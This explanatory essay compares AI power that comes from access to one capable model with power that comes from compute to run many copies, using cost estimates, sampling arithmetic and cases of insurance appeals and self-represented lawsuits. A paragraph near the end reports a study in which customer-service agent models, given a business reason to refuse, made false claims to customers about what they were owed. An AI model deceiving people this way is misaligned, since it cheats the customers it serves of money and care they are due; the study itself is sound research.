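# Which kinds of AI-enabled power depend on access to a model and which on the scale of compute

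## What is the difference between having a model and having compute?

People and organisations get power from artificial intelligence through a capable model and the computing capacity ("compute") to run it. People often run these two resources together in everyday talk. Someone with a laptop and a subscription can use a model. A government with a data centre may be able to use the same model and run a million copies of it at once. The extra copies hardly matter to a person who wants one letter translated, but they matter a great deal for translating a national library, which would take a single copy centuries.

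A use of AI is a *single-instance use* if one running copy, or a few, delivers most of the benefit. It is a *scale-dependent use* if the benefit keeps growing with the number of copies or the amount of text they process, or appears only above some large number. People usually class individual self-defence as single-instance, and surveillance and mass persuasion as scale-dependent. That is plausible, but it rests on guesses about how much work each job takes and what the work costs, which anyone can check against prices.

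### Why copying is cheap and running is not

A language model is a file of numbers called *weights*, or parameters. A developer sets the weights during training, by adjusting them over an enormous body of text until the model predicts that text well. *Inference* means running the trained model to get output. An *instance* is one running copy of the model, working on one task at a time. People call an instance an *agent* when it can plan, use software tools and carry on through many steps without a person directing each one. Models read and write in *tokens*, which are fragments of text or image data. A token is about three quarters of an English word, and sellers quote prices per million tokens.

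Model weights can be copied like any other file, at almost no cost. A model with 7 billion parameters, each compressed to 4 bits, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes how llama.cpp, a free program for running models on personal computers, used this kind of compression to fit such a model into an ordinary computer's memory, with some loss of quality.

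To run the model, a machine has to move billions of weights from memory to the processor and do arithmetic with them for every token it produces. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter (many models use only some of their weights for any given token). The research group Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, converts that to 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so a 400-word page would take roughly 50 to 320 trillion operations.

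A second instance working on a second task has to repeat all of that arithmetic. Operators can load one set of weights and serve many users from it, so a thousand instances don't need a thousand separate machines, but they still need a thousand tasks' worth of computation. Once a model is trained, the millionth copy of the file is about as easy to make as the second, but running it takes roughly as much computation as running the first.

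*Inference compute* is the computing capacity available to run a model. It limits how many instances an actor can run and how long each can run. Analysts often measure it in *H100-equivalents*, where one equals the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 AI chip.

### Two routes to a model

*Model access* means being able to run a given model at all. One way to get it is through a provider, which keeps the weights on its own machines and sells use of the model, usually through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model). The buyer needs no special hardware but, as Lee and colleagues point out, must accept the provider's choice of models, per-token billing and limits on how fast each customer can use the service. This is often the only way to use the newest models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technical blog's round-up, lists eight releases that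 month from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, none of which customers can download.

The other route is an *open-weight model*, one whose developer has published the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer cannot easily withdraw such a model, raise its price or cut off a customer it dislikes. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing the weights removes one constraint but does not settle who has power, because users are still limited by compute, engineering skill and know-how, all of which richer actors have more of. Provider access spares users the expense of running the machines but leaves them dependent on whoever runs them. Neither route by itself gives anyone a large number of instances.

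### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues use the phrase "agentic inequality" for the disparities in power and outcomes that may result from differences along three dimensions: whether people have agents, how good those agents are, and how many they have.

Availability is whether an actor can use even one agent. Part of this is structural: whether anybody sells or publishes a suitable agent where the actor lives, whether the law allows it, and whether the infrastructure to run it exists. The rest is practical: whether the actor can afford the agent, works in a language it supports, and has the skill to use it. The paper adds that access to a model is not enough, because a working agent also needs software that connects it to tools and keeps it on task, and few providers make that software well.

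Quality covers how well an individual agent reasons, how fast it runs, how reliable it is, which tools and databases it can reach, and its disposition (an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly at a customer help desk). The authors expect reasoning ability and tool use to matter most for inequality. Reasoning ability determines whether the agent can manage hard and valuable tasks, and tool use determines whether it can act in the world or only give advice. Gaps can close on one of these qualities and stay wide on another. For example, cheaper inference may bring strong reasoning to nearly everyone while a handful of firms still control what the agents can connect to.

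Quantity is how many agents an actor can run. More agents can try several approaches to a problem at once, and Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved performance on complex tasks, especially the harder ones. Several moderately capable agents may outperform one better agent, particularly if they differ in their underlying models, instructions or assigned roles. If the agents are very similar, their outputs overlap and the returns from adding more can fall sharply, so the number of agents is a poor measure of what they achieve.

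Model access corresponds roughly to availability and to much of quality, and inference compute to quantity. But an actor with more compute can also get better answers from a single instance, because many current models can "think" for longer before they answer. On OpenAI's price list for enterprise customers, longer thinking doesn't change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens.

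Sharp and colleagues treat quantity as its own dimension, distinct from the advantage richer people have always had in owning more and better equipment, because running many agents in parallel is closer to directing a workforce than to using a better tool. An accountant with an excellent spreadsheet works faster but still has to do the work. An agent can pursue a goal on its own, so a person with a thousand agents can assign a thousand goals. What that person can get done is then limited by the money for tokens and the ability to divide up and check the work, rather than by the hours in the day.

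Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* relays a November 2026 claim by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that 1,000 agents took 30 hours to rewrite an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. That is 30,000 agent-hours. A customer running one instance of the same model would have needed more than three years, assuming that the work divides perfectly and the thousand agents wasted no effort on coordination (they surely wasted some). Anthropic was demonstrating its own product, so the example shows what is possible on a task chosen to suit. Ordinary heavy use is much smaller in scale, but it is already parallel. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the top one per cent of daily users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, equivalent to at least two and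 a half agents running around the clock.

### The cost of one agent and of a million

Epoch AI guessed how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run, and its figures give a starting point for pricing an agent's working day. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens. At $10 per million output tokens, the price Epoch AI used, one agent costs $8 to $80 a day, compared with $50 to $100 an hour for a software engineer.

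A million such agents cost $8 million to $80 million a day, or $2 billion to $20 billion over 250 working days. Many individuals could afford one agent, but only states and very large companies could afford a million.

The $10 price has held up, in a way. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* gives exactly that figure for output from GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026 as its model for everyday work. The company's top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $40, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports the same $40 for Anthropic's. At the bottom of OpenAI's enterprise list stands GPT-6 Luna, at 50 cents. With the token range unchanged, the bill moves by a factor of 80 according to the model:

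| Model | Output price per million tokens | One agent, per day | A million agents, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $0.40 to $4 | $0.4 to $4 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $8 to $80 | $8 to $80 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $32 to $320 | $32 to $320 million |

None of these prices will last long. OpenAI cut the price of one small model by 80 per cent that summer, about five weeks after announcing the model (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*).

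The token range is less certain than the price. It comes from a 2025 model on software tasks, and there are reasons to think it could be too high or too low. Epoch AI priced every token at the output rate, but many of an agent's tokens go to rereading earlier material, for which providers charge far less. On GPT-6.2 Sol, this "cached" input costs 10 cents per million tokens. If 7 of an agent's 8 million tokens were cached input and the last million were output, the day would cost $10.70 instead of $80. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same job, as OpenAI claims for its latest two in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

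However, people now give agents longer and harder work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the median member of the company's research staff used more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The staff ran 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. If a tenth of them spend at least $7,000 a day and another four tenths at least $600, the average is at least $940 per person, or about $300 per agent-workday. That is well above the original range's upper limit of $80, but part of the gap probably comes from using more expensive models, and a leading AI laboratory is not a typical customer. The $8 to $80 range is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for routine work.

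Besides money, rate limits are an obstacle to running a million agents. If the work were spread over eight hours, the agents would use between 1.7 and 17 billion tokens a minute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for the September 2026 model, caps customers in the highest listed tier at 40 million tokens a minute, so a million agents would need roughly 40 to 400 times the largest published limit. The lowest paid tier allows 500,000 a minute, enough for about 30 agents at the heavy end of the range. To exceed the published limits, an actor would need a special arrangement with a provider or its own chips, and few actors have many chips.

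### The dispute over broad access

Supporters of broad access hope that giving everyone a capable model will act as a check on the powerful. Sharp and colleagues suggest that consumers' agents could compare offers and flag deceptive pricing, and that small campaign groups could draft policy proposals that once required paid staff. Critics answer that the powerful will have the same models and run far more copies of them, enough to flood a public consultation or write propaganda tailored to each reader. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work by Widder and others, which argues that even the most open models do not let people participate meaningfully while a few firms hold the compute for training and running them. OpenAI, which sells access to its models, concedes part of this in *The Participation Economy*, warning that incumbents' advantages could compound if only the largest institutions can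 afford the most capable agents.

Much of the disagreement depends on which uses each side has in mind. Someone who uses an agent to fill in a benefits form loses nothing when a neighbour runs a thousand agents. But if the agent is haggling with a company's agents, the person is in a *contest*, where each side's result depends on its effort relative to the other's. The company's greater number of agents may then undo much of what the person gained by having one.

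## How can you tell whether a use depends on access or on scale?

An analyst can tell single-instance uses from scale-dependent ones by taking a task with a definite goal and estimating what an actor would get from 1 instance, from 1,000 and from 1,000,000. The goal has to be definite because "translation" could mean translating one letter or a whole library.

The benefit of running more instances of a model can follow four patterns. It *levels off early* for someone who wants a tenancy agreement explained. Out of a thousand instances, the first would provide nearly all the benefit, a second might catch a mistake, and the other 998 would mostly repeat them. The benefit *grows in proportion* for an archive with ten million handwritten pages to transcribe, where twice as many instances transcribe twice as many pages a day until none are left.

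Some benefits *appear only above a threshold*. Suppose a court gives a company ten days to search two million pages and hand over the relevant ones. Searching half of them won't satisfy the court, so the company gains little until it has enough instances of a model to finish in time (about 70, at 30 seconds a page). Other benefits *depend on scale relative to an opponent's*. If two people's agents are trying to buy the last ticket for a concert, and every attempt is equally likely to get through first, each person's chance of getting the ticket is their share of the attempts.

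| Task | 1 instance | 1,000 instances | 1,000,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a tenancy agreement (levels off early) | Nearly all the benefit | Slightly more | No more |
| Transcribing 10 million pages, one minute each (proportional) | 19 years | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| Searching 2 million pages within ten days (threshold) | 1.4% read at the deadline | Finished in 17 hours | Finished in one minute |
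| Buying the last ticket against a rival with 1,000 instances (ratio) | 0.1% chance | 50% chance | 99.9% chance |

Only the tenancy agreement is a single-instance use. The other three depend on scale, but not all of them require unusual resources. Seventy agents working around the clock for ten days would work 2,100 eight-hour shifts, which would cost roughly $17,000 to $170,000 at the earlier estimate of $8 to $80 a shift. A company in a large lawsuit can afford that. So it also matters roughly how many instances a scale-dependent use needs and what they cost.

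When two buyers compete for one ticket, no fixed number of AI instances is enough to secure it. A buyer running a million instances will almost certainly beat a rival running a thousand. But if the rival also runs a million, each has a 50 per cent chance, the same as if both had run a thousand, and both have spent a thousand times as much.

### When many people have one instance each

The table covers one actor adding instances. If a model is spread widely, a million people might instead have one instance each. Whether they can do as much as one actor with a million instances depends on how their separate efforts combine. Economists have studied this for *public goods*, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone, no matter who pays for them.

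In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined two alternatives to the usual assumption that contributions add up. Under that assumption, the *sum-of-efforts* case, the total is x₁ + x₂ + …, where each x is one person's contribution. In the *weakest-link* case only the smallest contribution counts, and in the *best-shot* case only the largest.

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian 2004) applies the three cases to the reliability of computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defences. The defence is sum-of-efforts if the strength of a single wall depends on everyone's combined labour, weakest-link if attackers can come over the wall at its lowest point, and best-shot if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

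The best-shot rule applies to things like a mathematical proof or a free guide to a confusing tax form. Once one person has published a good one, everybody has it. Wide access helps because more people try, and one of them may know something the others don't. But a single well-equipped team could do just as well, and everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to do the work. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) predicted that this free riding would be greatest under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule, and its laboratory results strongly confirmed the prediction. The best-shot rule also applies to harm. If one person with a model could do serious damage to everyone, each additional user adds to the chance that somebody will.

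When the result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, a million people running one AI instance each can in principle match one actor running a million. They could, for instance, check the published vote counts from every polling station in a country. Wide access works best as a counterweight in such cases, but only if people take part. In Varian's model, the person with the highest benefit relative to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. That extreme result follows from simple assumptions, and real volunteers do better. Still, the number of instances people could run is a poor guide to the number they will run for a common purpose.

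Weakest-link situations are common in security. If five relatives share a bank account, a fraudster has to fool only one of them. Giving the least careful relative any decent model might make the account safer, but giving the most careful one a better model, or a thousand copies of it, would not. Wide access therefore matters more than scale here, but it has to reach everyone. Varian finds that when effort is harder for some people than for others, larger groups are less reliable in weakest-link situations, because they are more likely to include someone who finds effort very hard. Larger groups are more reliable when security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts.

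Most real cases are mixtures. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the 1983 paper, describes a range between weakest-link and sum-of-efforts. Each contribution gets a weight based on its rank from smallest to largest. If every weight is 1, the result is a plain sum, and if only the smallest contribution has any weight, it is weakest-link. Weights that decline along the ranking describe a group in which the careless members matter most but the careful ones still affect the result.

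### Buying a better answer to one question

An actor can also use extra compute on a single question, by letting a model think for longer or by running many attempts and keeping the best. This is the main complication for the test, because a use that seems to need only one instance may still benefit from scale.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what happens if AI developers get most of their progress from extra inference instead of larger training runs. Before that shift, about a dollar a day bought everyone the same quality of assistance. Ord compares this with Andy Warhol's remark that the President drinks the same Coke as everybody else and no amount of money can buy a better one. When extra inference improves answers, people who pay more can get better answers. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version of its service that used the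 most inference.

Open-weight models are also less valuable to people with little compute when the models' abilities depend on heavy inference. The developer supplies the training compute before publishing the weights, but users must supply the inference compute for every question. They must also choose between giving each task more inference and running more tasks, since chips that give each task a hundred times more inference can run only one per cent as many.

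According to Ord, extra inference helps most with tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, as in some mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time or require methodical reasoning. It would add little on questions that a person can answer at a glance. Many techniques also reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help, although Ord notes that the labs were raising those plateaus quickly. Even so, an actor could use 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on the few tasks that matter most to it, and for those tasks it would in effect have a better model than anyone else.

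### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The benefit of trying again has a simple formula. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance of success per attempt, p, is 1 per cent, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success and 300 give 95 per cent. When p is small, reaching 95 per cent takes about 3/p attempts. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would therefore need about 300,000, while one that succeeds half the time needs five. The chance of at least one success also levels off as attempts increase, at a point that depends on the quality of the model. A task that depends on scale with a weak model can be done by a single instance of a strong one, so any classification of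 uses needs redoing as models improve.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with models that are now old. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, a set of real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250 attempts at each. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43 per cent.

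Several attempts with a cheap model could also beat one attempt with an expensive one. Five tries by the DeepSeek model, at 0.72 cents each, solved 29.6 per cent of the bugs, while one try by OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24 per cent and cost 13 cents. This is encouraging for people who can afford a few runs of a cheaper model but not the top one.

The formula depends on two conditions, however, and both often fail.

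**The attempts must be independent.** A model that fails at a problem once will probably fail again, because the problem is usually one it is bad at. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, solves problems from one mathematics test set 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten tries would solve 96 per cent of them. Its measured success rates imply only 61 per cent, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to another model may not help much, because Google's Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two models' success rates.

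Brown and colleagues' results include a more extreme case, in which Gemma-2B solved 0.02 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems on one try. If every problem had that chance of being solved on each try, the formula would predict 86 per cent after 10,000 tries, but the model reached 7.1 per cent. The older Pythia models solved none of the same problems after 10,000 tries, and scale gives no benefit when p is zero.

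**Someone must be able to recognise a correct answer.** Brown and colleagues distinguish *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from the ability to pick that attempt out. On mathematics word problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised Llama's coverage from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. But when a majority vote or a second model that scored the answers chose the final answer, success rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

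A checker that makes even a few mistakes can limit how much repeated attempts help. Iyengar derives a formula for a user who picks at random among the answers that pass a check. The chance of picking a correct one after k attempts is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k), where a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted. If the earlier model with a 1 per cent success rate has a checker that accepts every correct answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones, the user has a 44 per cent chance of choosing a correct answer after 100 attempts, compared with 63 per cent for a perfect checker. With this checker, more attempts can never raise the chance much above 50 per cent, because about half the answers it accepts are wrong.

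*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same problem in practice. The more attempts a model needed before one passed the check, the more likely that pass was to be false. Even software tests let some wrong solutions through, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out, so some of the DeepSeek model's 56 per cent may be incorrect fixes that passed the tests.

### What more money bought on open mathematical problems

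More recently, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The recognition condition therefore holds almost perfectly, and the remaining question is whether spending more produces more proofs.

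Within the same fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, at costs of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. In Ord's scenario, training has roughly stalled and most further gains come from inference. These results suggest that access to the newest model can still matter more than a few hundred dollars of extra inference on an older one.

The researchers then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five problems, at a cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. That is eleven times the money for two and a half times as many solutions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against reading the five as a benchmark score, since budgets, agent set-ups and the number of tries all varied. The comparison also depends on where the budget limit is set. GPT-6 Astra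 solved a third problem during the benchmark run, but it did not count because its $405 cost was over the limit.

GPT-6 Astra's successes were concentrated in five problems. It solved one in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. It made 172 attempts on 56 other problems and solved none. Overall, 14 of the 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7 per cent. If each attempt had a 7 per cent chance of success, we would expect it to have solved about 13 problems instead of five. One run was enough for the two problems it solved every time. Repetition was probably worthwhile for the two it solved once in three attempts, but for most of the others, a few more attempts of the same kind did not help.

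AI systems have solved some of those 56 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. At least five of the 17 must come from the 56 on which GPT-6 Astra had failed repeatedly. The page does not show how much of that progress came from a better model and how much from greater spending.

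The test therefore has to measure both breadth, meaning how many separate tasks the actor has, and depth, meaning how much a single task gains from more inference. Explaining a tenancy agreement involves few tasks, and extra inference soon stops helping. Proving a famous conjecture is a single task, but it may gain a great deal from more inference.

### What cheaper inference changes

A lower price helps most with tasks of a fixed size. GPT-6 Astra solved one of the Erdős problems in four attempts out of four, for between $154 and $249. An 80 per cent price cut, like the one OpenAI made to a small model that summer, would reduce that to between $31 and $50. The price of a fixed task can keep falling until nearly anyone can afford it, and so can the price of reaching a threshold, if the threshold doesn't change. After the same cut, ten days' work by 70 agents would cost $3,400 to $34,000.

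Contests are different because the result depends on how much each side can run relative to the other. At a price of c dollars per instance, an actor with B dollars can run B/c instances and an opponent with D dollars can run D/c, so the ratio between them is B/D whatever the price. Someone with $100 against an opponent with $100,000 is outnumbered a thousand to one at any price they both pay. If the result depends on the difference between the two efforts, as in Varian's short treatment of attackers and defenders, a lower price with fixed budgets widens the richer side's lead.

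Unequal prices can change the ratio. A company that owns its chips or negotiates a discount can run more instances per dollar than a customer who pays the list price. The ratio can also matter less when the amount of useful work is limited. A dispute over a £300 deposit, for example, involves only so many relevant rules and documents. Once inference is cheap enough for the tenant's agent to find them all, another thousand agents would find little more for the landlord.

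## What can a person do with one capable model?

The uses people class as single-instance mostly involve reading a limited amount of text and writing a short response. A person might want to understand a contract, contest a bill, search a set of public records, check a suspicious message or find out who is watching them. One instance can usually handle the reading, often for a few dollars. The evidence is mixed on whether the person then gets the result they wanted, such as a refund or an operation.

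### Reading documents

A 30-page contract with 400 words a page is about 16,000 tokens. Having a model read it would cost 64 cents at $40 per million tokens, the output price of the most expensive models in the earlier table. The actual cost would be lower, because providers charge less for input than for output.

A campaigner who obtains 10,000 pages of council records could have a model read them all. One reading takes about 5.3 million tokens. An instance would probably work in batches and write a 100-token note on each page, which adds a million tokens. Reading all the notes together, to connect a payment on one page with a name on another, adds a million more. If every token were charged at the output price, the job would cost $73 on GPT-6.2 Sol, at $10 per million tokens, about $4 on GPT-6 Luna and about $290 on the top models. The true cost should be lower because most of the tokens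 are input, which is cheaper, although scanned pages can take more tokens than plain text. A person reading a page a minute would need 167 hours.

Small groups already use a single model to process large collections of documents. In November 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives released about 20,000 pages from the estate of the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Two programmers, Luke Igel and Riley Walz, used Google's Gemini model to extract the emails from the scans and put them online as a searchable mailbox.

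The cost of document analysis grows with the number of pages. Analyzing ten million pages would cost up to $73,000 on GPT-6.2 Sol, which a large newspaper might pay but most individuals could not. So a single instance is enough for the documents one person is likely to obtain, while analyzing a national archive depends on the scale of compute. The model can find only what the records contain. A reader can check a page the model points to, but is much less likely to notice a page it missed.

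Spotting scams is even cheaper. Screening 100 messages a day, at 500 tokens each, would take about 18 million tokens a year, which would cost $9 on GPT-6 Luna. But you often can't tell from the text of a message whether the sender is genuine, so someone still has to check, for example by ringing the bank.

### Contesting a bill or a refused claim

One American family used Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, to contest a $195,000 hospital bill. According to Business Today's *Claude AI helps US family slash $195,000 hospital bill to $33,000*, which relays a Business Insider report, the hospital first gave only broad categories of charges. The family asked for an itemised invoice, in which Claude flagged possible duplicate charges and overlapping services. After several rounds of discussion, the hospital reduced the balance to about $33,000. The reduction depended on the family getting an itemised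 invoice for Claude to check and on the hospital being willing to revise the bill.

Drafting an insurance appeal with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost a patient about a dollar. Suppose the patient gives the model 150 pages of policy documents and medical records (80,000 tokens), and the model reads them once, rereads them nine times while drafting, and writes 20,000 tokens. The first reading costs at most 80 cents, the rereading 7 cents at the cached price, and the writing 20 cents.

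Few people appeal denied health insurance claims. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health-policy research organisation KFF, covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and patients appealed roughly three in every thousand of those denials. Insurers upheld 66 per cent of the appealed denials.

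Several services now use AI to write appeals of health insurance denials. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, does it for free. iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025) describes a woman whose insurer stopped covering the ADHD drug she had taken for more than a decade. Her appeals failed twice, and she won after turning to Counterforce. A company called Claimable charges $50 a case and reports that about three in four users get their denials reversed, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. Claimable uses a language model confined to a curated collection of medical studies, insurance law and earlier appeals. In April 2026 the service covered only 28 conditions.

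Claimable's three in four isn comparable with the one in three that KFF's figures imply, because Claimable reports its own results and covers only selected conditions. People also often won appeals before these tools became common. IBTimes UK's *Health Insurance Denied Your Claim?* cites a 2022 survey by Miranda Yaver, a health-policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, in which 52 per cent of the respondents who appealed succeeded. The biggest effect of AI here may be that more people appeal. That would still be a large benefit, and one instance per person is enough to provide it.

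A good appeal letter can't do much about a rule that excludes the treatment. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* examined appeals over GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Success rates stayed low from 2020 to 2025, and by 2025 about half of the unfavourable decisions involved prescriptions for unapproved uses.

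It is also hard to separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the pressure around it. In September 2026 Donald Grant, a psychologist in California with a deteriorating spinal cord, asked UnitedHealthcare to cover a surgeon outside its network. Claimable helped him produce an eleven-page appeal citing federal regulations and case law. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top* reports that he emailed it to the chief executive of the insurer's parent company and copied in the state attorney general, other officials and two reporters. UnitedHealthcare approved the surgery. The legal argument alone might have been enough, but one case can't settle that, and emails to officials would be much less effective if a million patients sent them.

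### How well agents handle a whole case

Besides writing a letter, the patient may also need to find out which insurer pays, get a prescription and follow up with a supplier. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) turned 47 real cases from patient advocates into simulations and ran 14 models three times on each case. An agent passed if it reached every required outcome without breaking a procedural rule, for example by sharing records without the patient's consent.

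| Model | Reached all outcomes | Passed every check | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | $5.46 |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | $2.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 62.4% | 48.9% | $1.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.0% | 36.9% | $0.20 |
| MiniMax M3 (open-weight) | 27.7% | 17.0% | $0.29 |

The obstacle is reliability, not money. Even the best models failed about half the time, and on the hardest 23 cases none passed more than 29 per cent of its runs. The models did better when judged only on whether they reached the outcome, and a patient might not care about every broken rule. Some violations could still do real harm, because an agent can't take back records it has sent to the wrong party.

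Running more instances would help only a little. Claude Opus 5 passed 52.5 per cent of its runs but passed all three runs on only 27.7 per cent of the cases, so it often succeeded in one run of a case and failed in another. In a simulation one could keep the successful run, but a real patient usually can't withdraw an appeal and try again, so someone would have to recognise the better plan before acting on it.

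Information helped far more. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a verified route through each case, their pass rates rose from 29.8 to 91.5 per cent and from 44.0 to 97.2 per cent. All the agents already had 15 general guides to patient advocacy, so they lacked knowledge of whom to ask in the particular case, in what order, and with what permission. An experienced advocate has some of that knowledge, but a thousand copies of a model without it would probably call many of the wrong people.

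### Going to court without a lawyer

As many people get the same kind of help, more are suing without a lawyer. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports research by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy showing that people representing themselves in US federal courts filed about 23,000 new suits a year between 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in 2025. One self-represented plaintiff, a Google engineering manager named Zhong, had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations over a discrimination case before he and his son drafted the complaint with AI.

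The extra filings have not brought a higher success rate. Self-represented litigants won fewer than 1 per cent of cases both before and after AI became common. Judges dismissed about 60 per cent of their cases before and 63 per cent after. *The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson, a legal scholar at the University of Miami, found that courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of complaints with signs of AI-written text and 53.6 per cent of the others.

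When more people file cases, more can get something even if the success rate stays flat. Shah and Levy found that settlements rose from roughly 20 to 23 per cent of self-represented cases. If those shares applied to each year's filings, settlements would have doubled from about 4,600 to 9,500 a year. The amounts may have been tiny, and many recent cases are unfinished. But a person who would otherwise not have filed a case may reasonably count a small settlement as a gain.

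The higher dismissal rate could come from weaker claims even if AI improves every complaint, because people who could not find a lawyer to take a weak claim can now file it themselves. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy's paper cannot prove that AI caused the increase. But KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection, filed that year in two California counties.

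Relying on bad legal advice from an AI model can leave a person worse off than having no advice. An Australian employment tribunal ordered a former Aldi worker to pay AUD 1,230 in costs after he relied on AI-generated arguments for a claim he should have known would fail, according to Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*. The same article describes a database of 295 Australian cases in which a court or tribunal identified problematic use of AI, such as invented case law. Self-represented litigants accounted for 81 per cent of the cases.

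### When the institution automates too

A patient with an AI-written appeal may face an insurer that also uses AI. KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* reports that executives at nearly every major US health insurer told investors in 2026 that AI coverage decisions would help save money. Patent filings from subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group describe software that could request approval for a treatment, deny the request, appeal the denial and review the appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, which summarises an advocacy group's report on the patents, acknowledges that the filings don't show anyone has deployed the software.

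Some of these systems may make mistakes that an appeal can correct. Plaintiffs are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm used in decisions about care after a hospital stay. They allege that more than 90 per cent of the denials were reversed on appeal, according to *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026). If the allegation is true, patients would benefit greatly from a tool that gets more of them to appeal.

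A company's agent might also lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents in eight fields, including health insurance claims and airline refunds. The researchers first confirmed that each model could identify what the customer was owed, then gave it a business reason to refuse. Without an instruction to deceive, some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several fields. Most models deceived substantially more when explicitly told to lie. The simulated customer could look up the policy. A single copy of a real customer's own model could do the same, provided the company publishes the policy and the customer has the relevant records.

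The success rates of early users also may not last once everyone has the same tool. If patients appealed 10 per cent of the 85 million denials instead of 0.3 per cent, insurers would receive 8.5 million appeals a year, about 32 times as many. Preparing them would cost $46 million at $5.46 each, the highest cost in the patient-advocacy test. Insurers would have to settle more claims, hire reviewers or automate the reviews.

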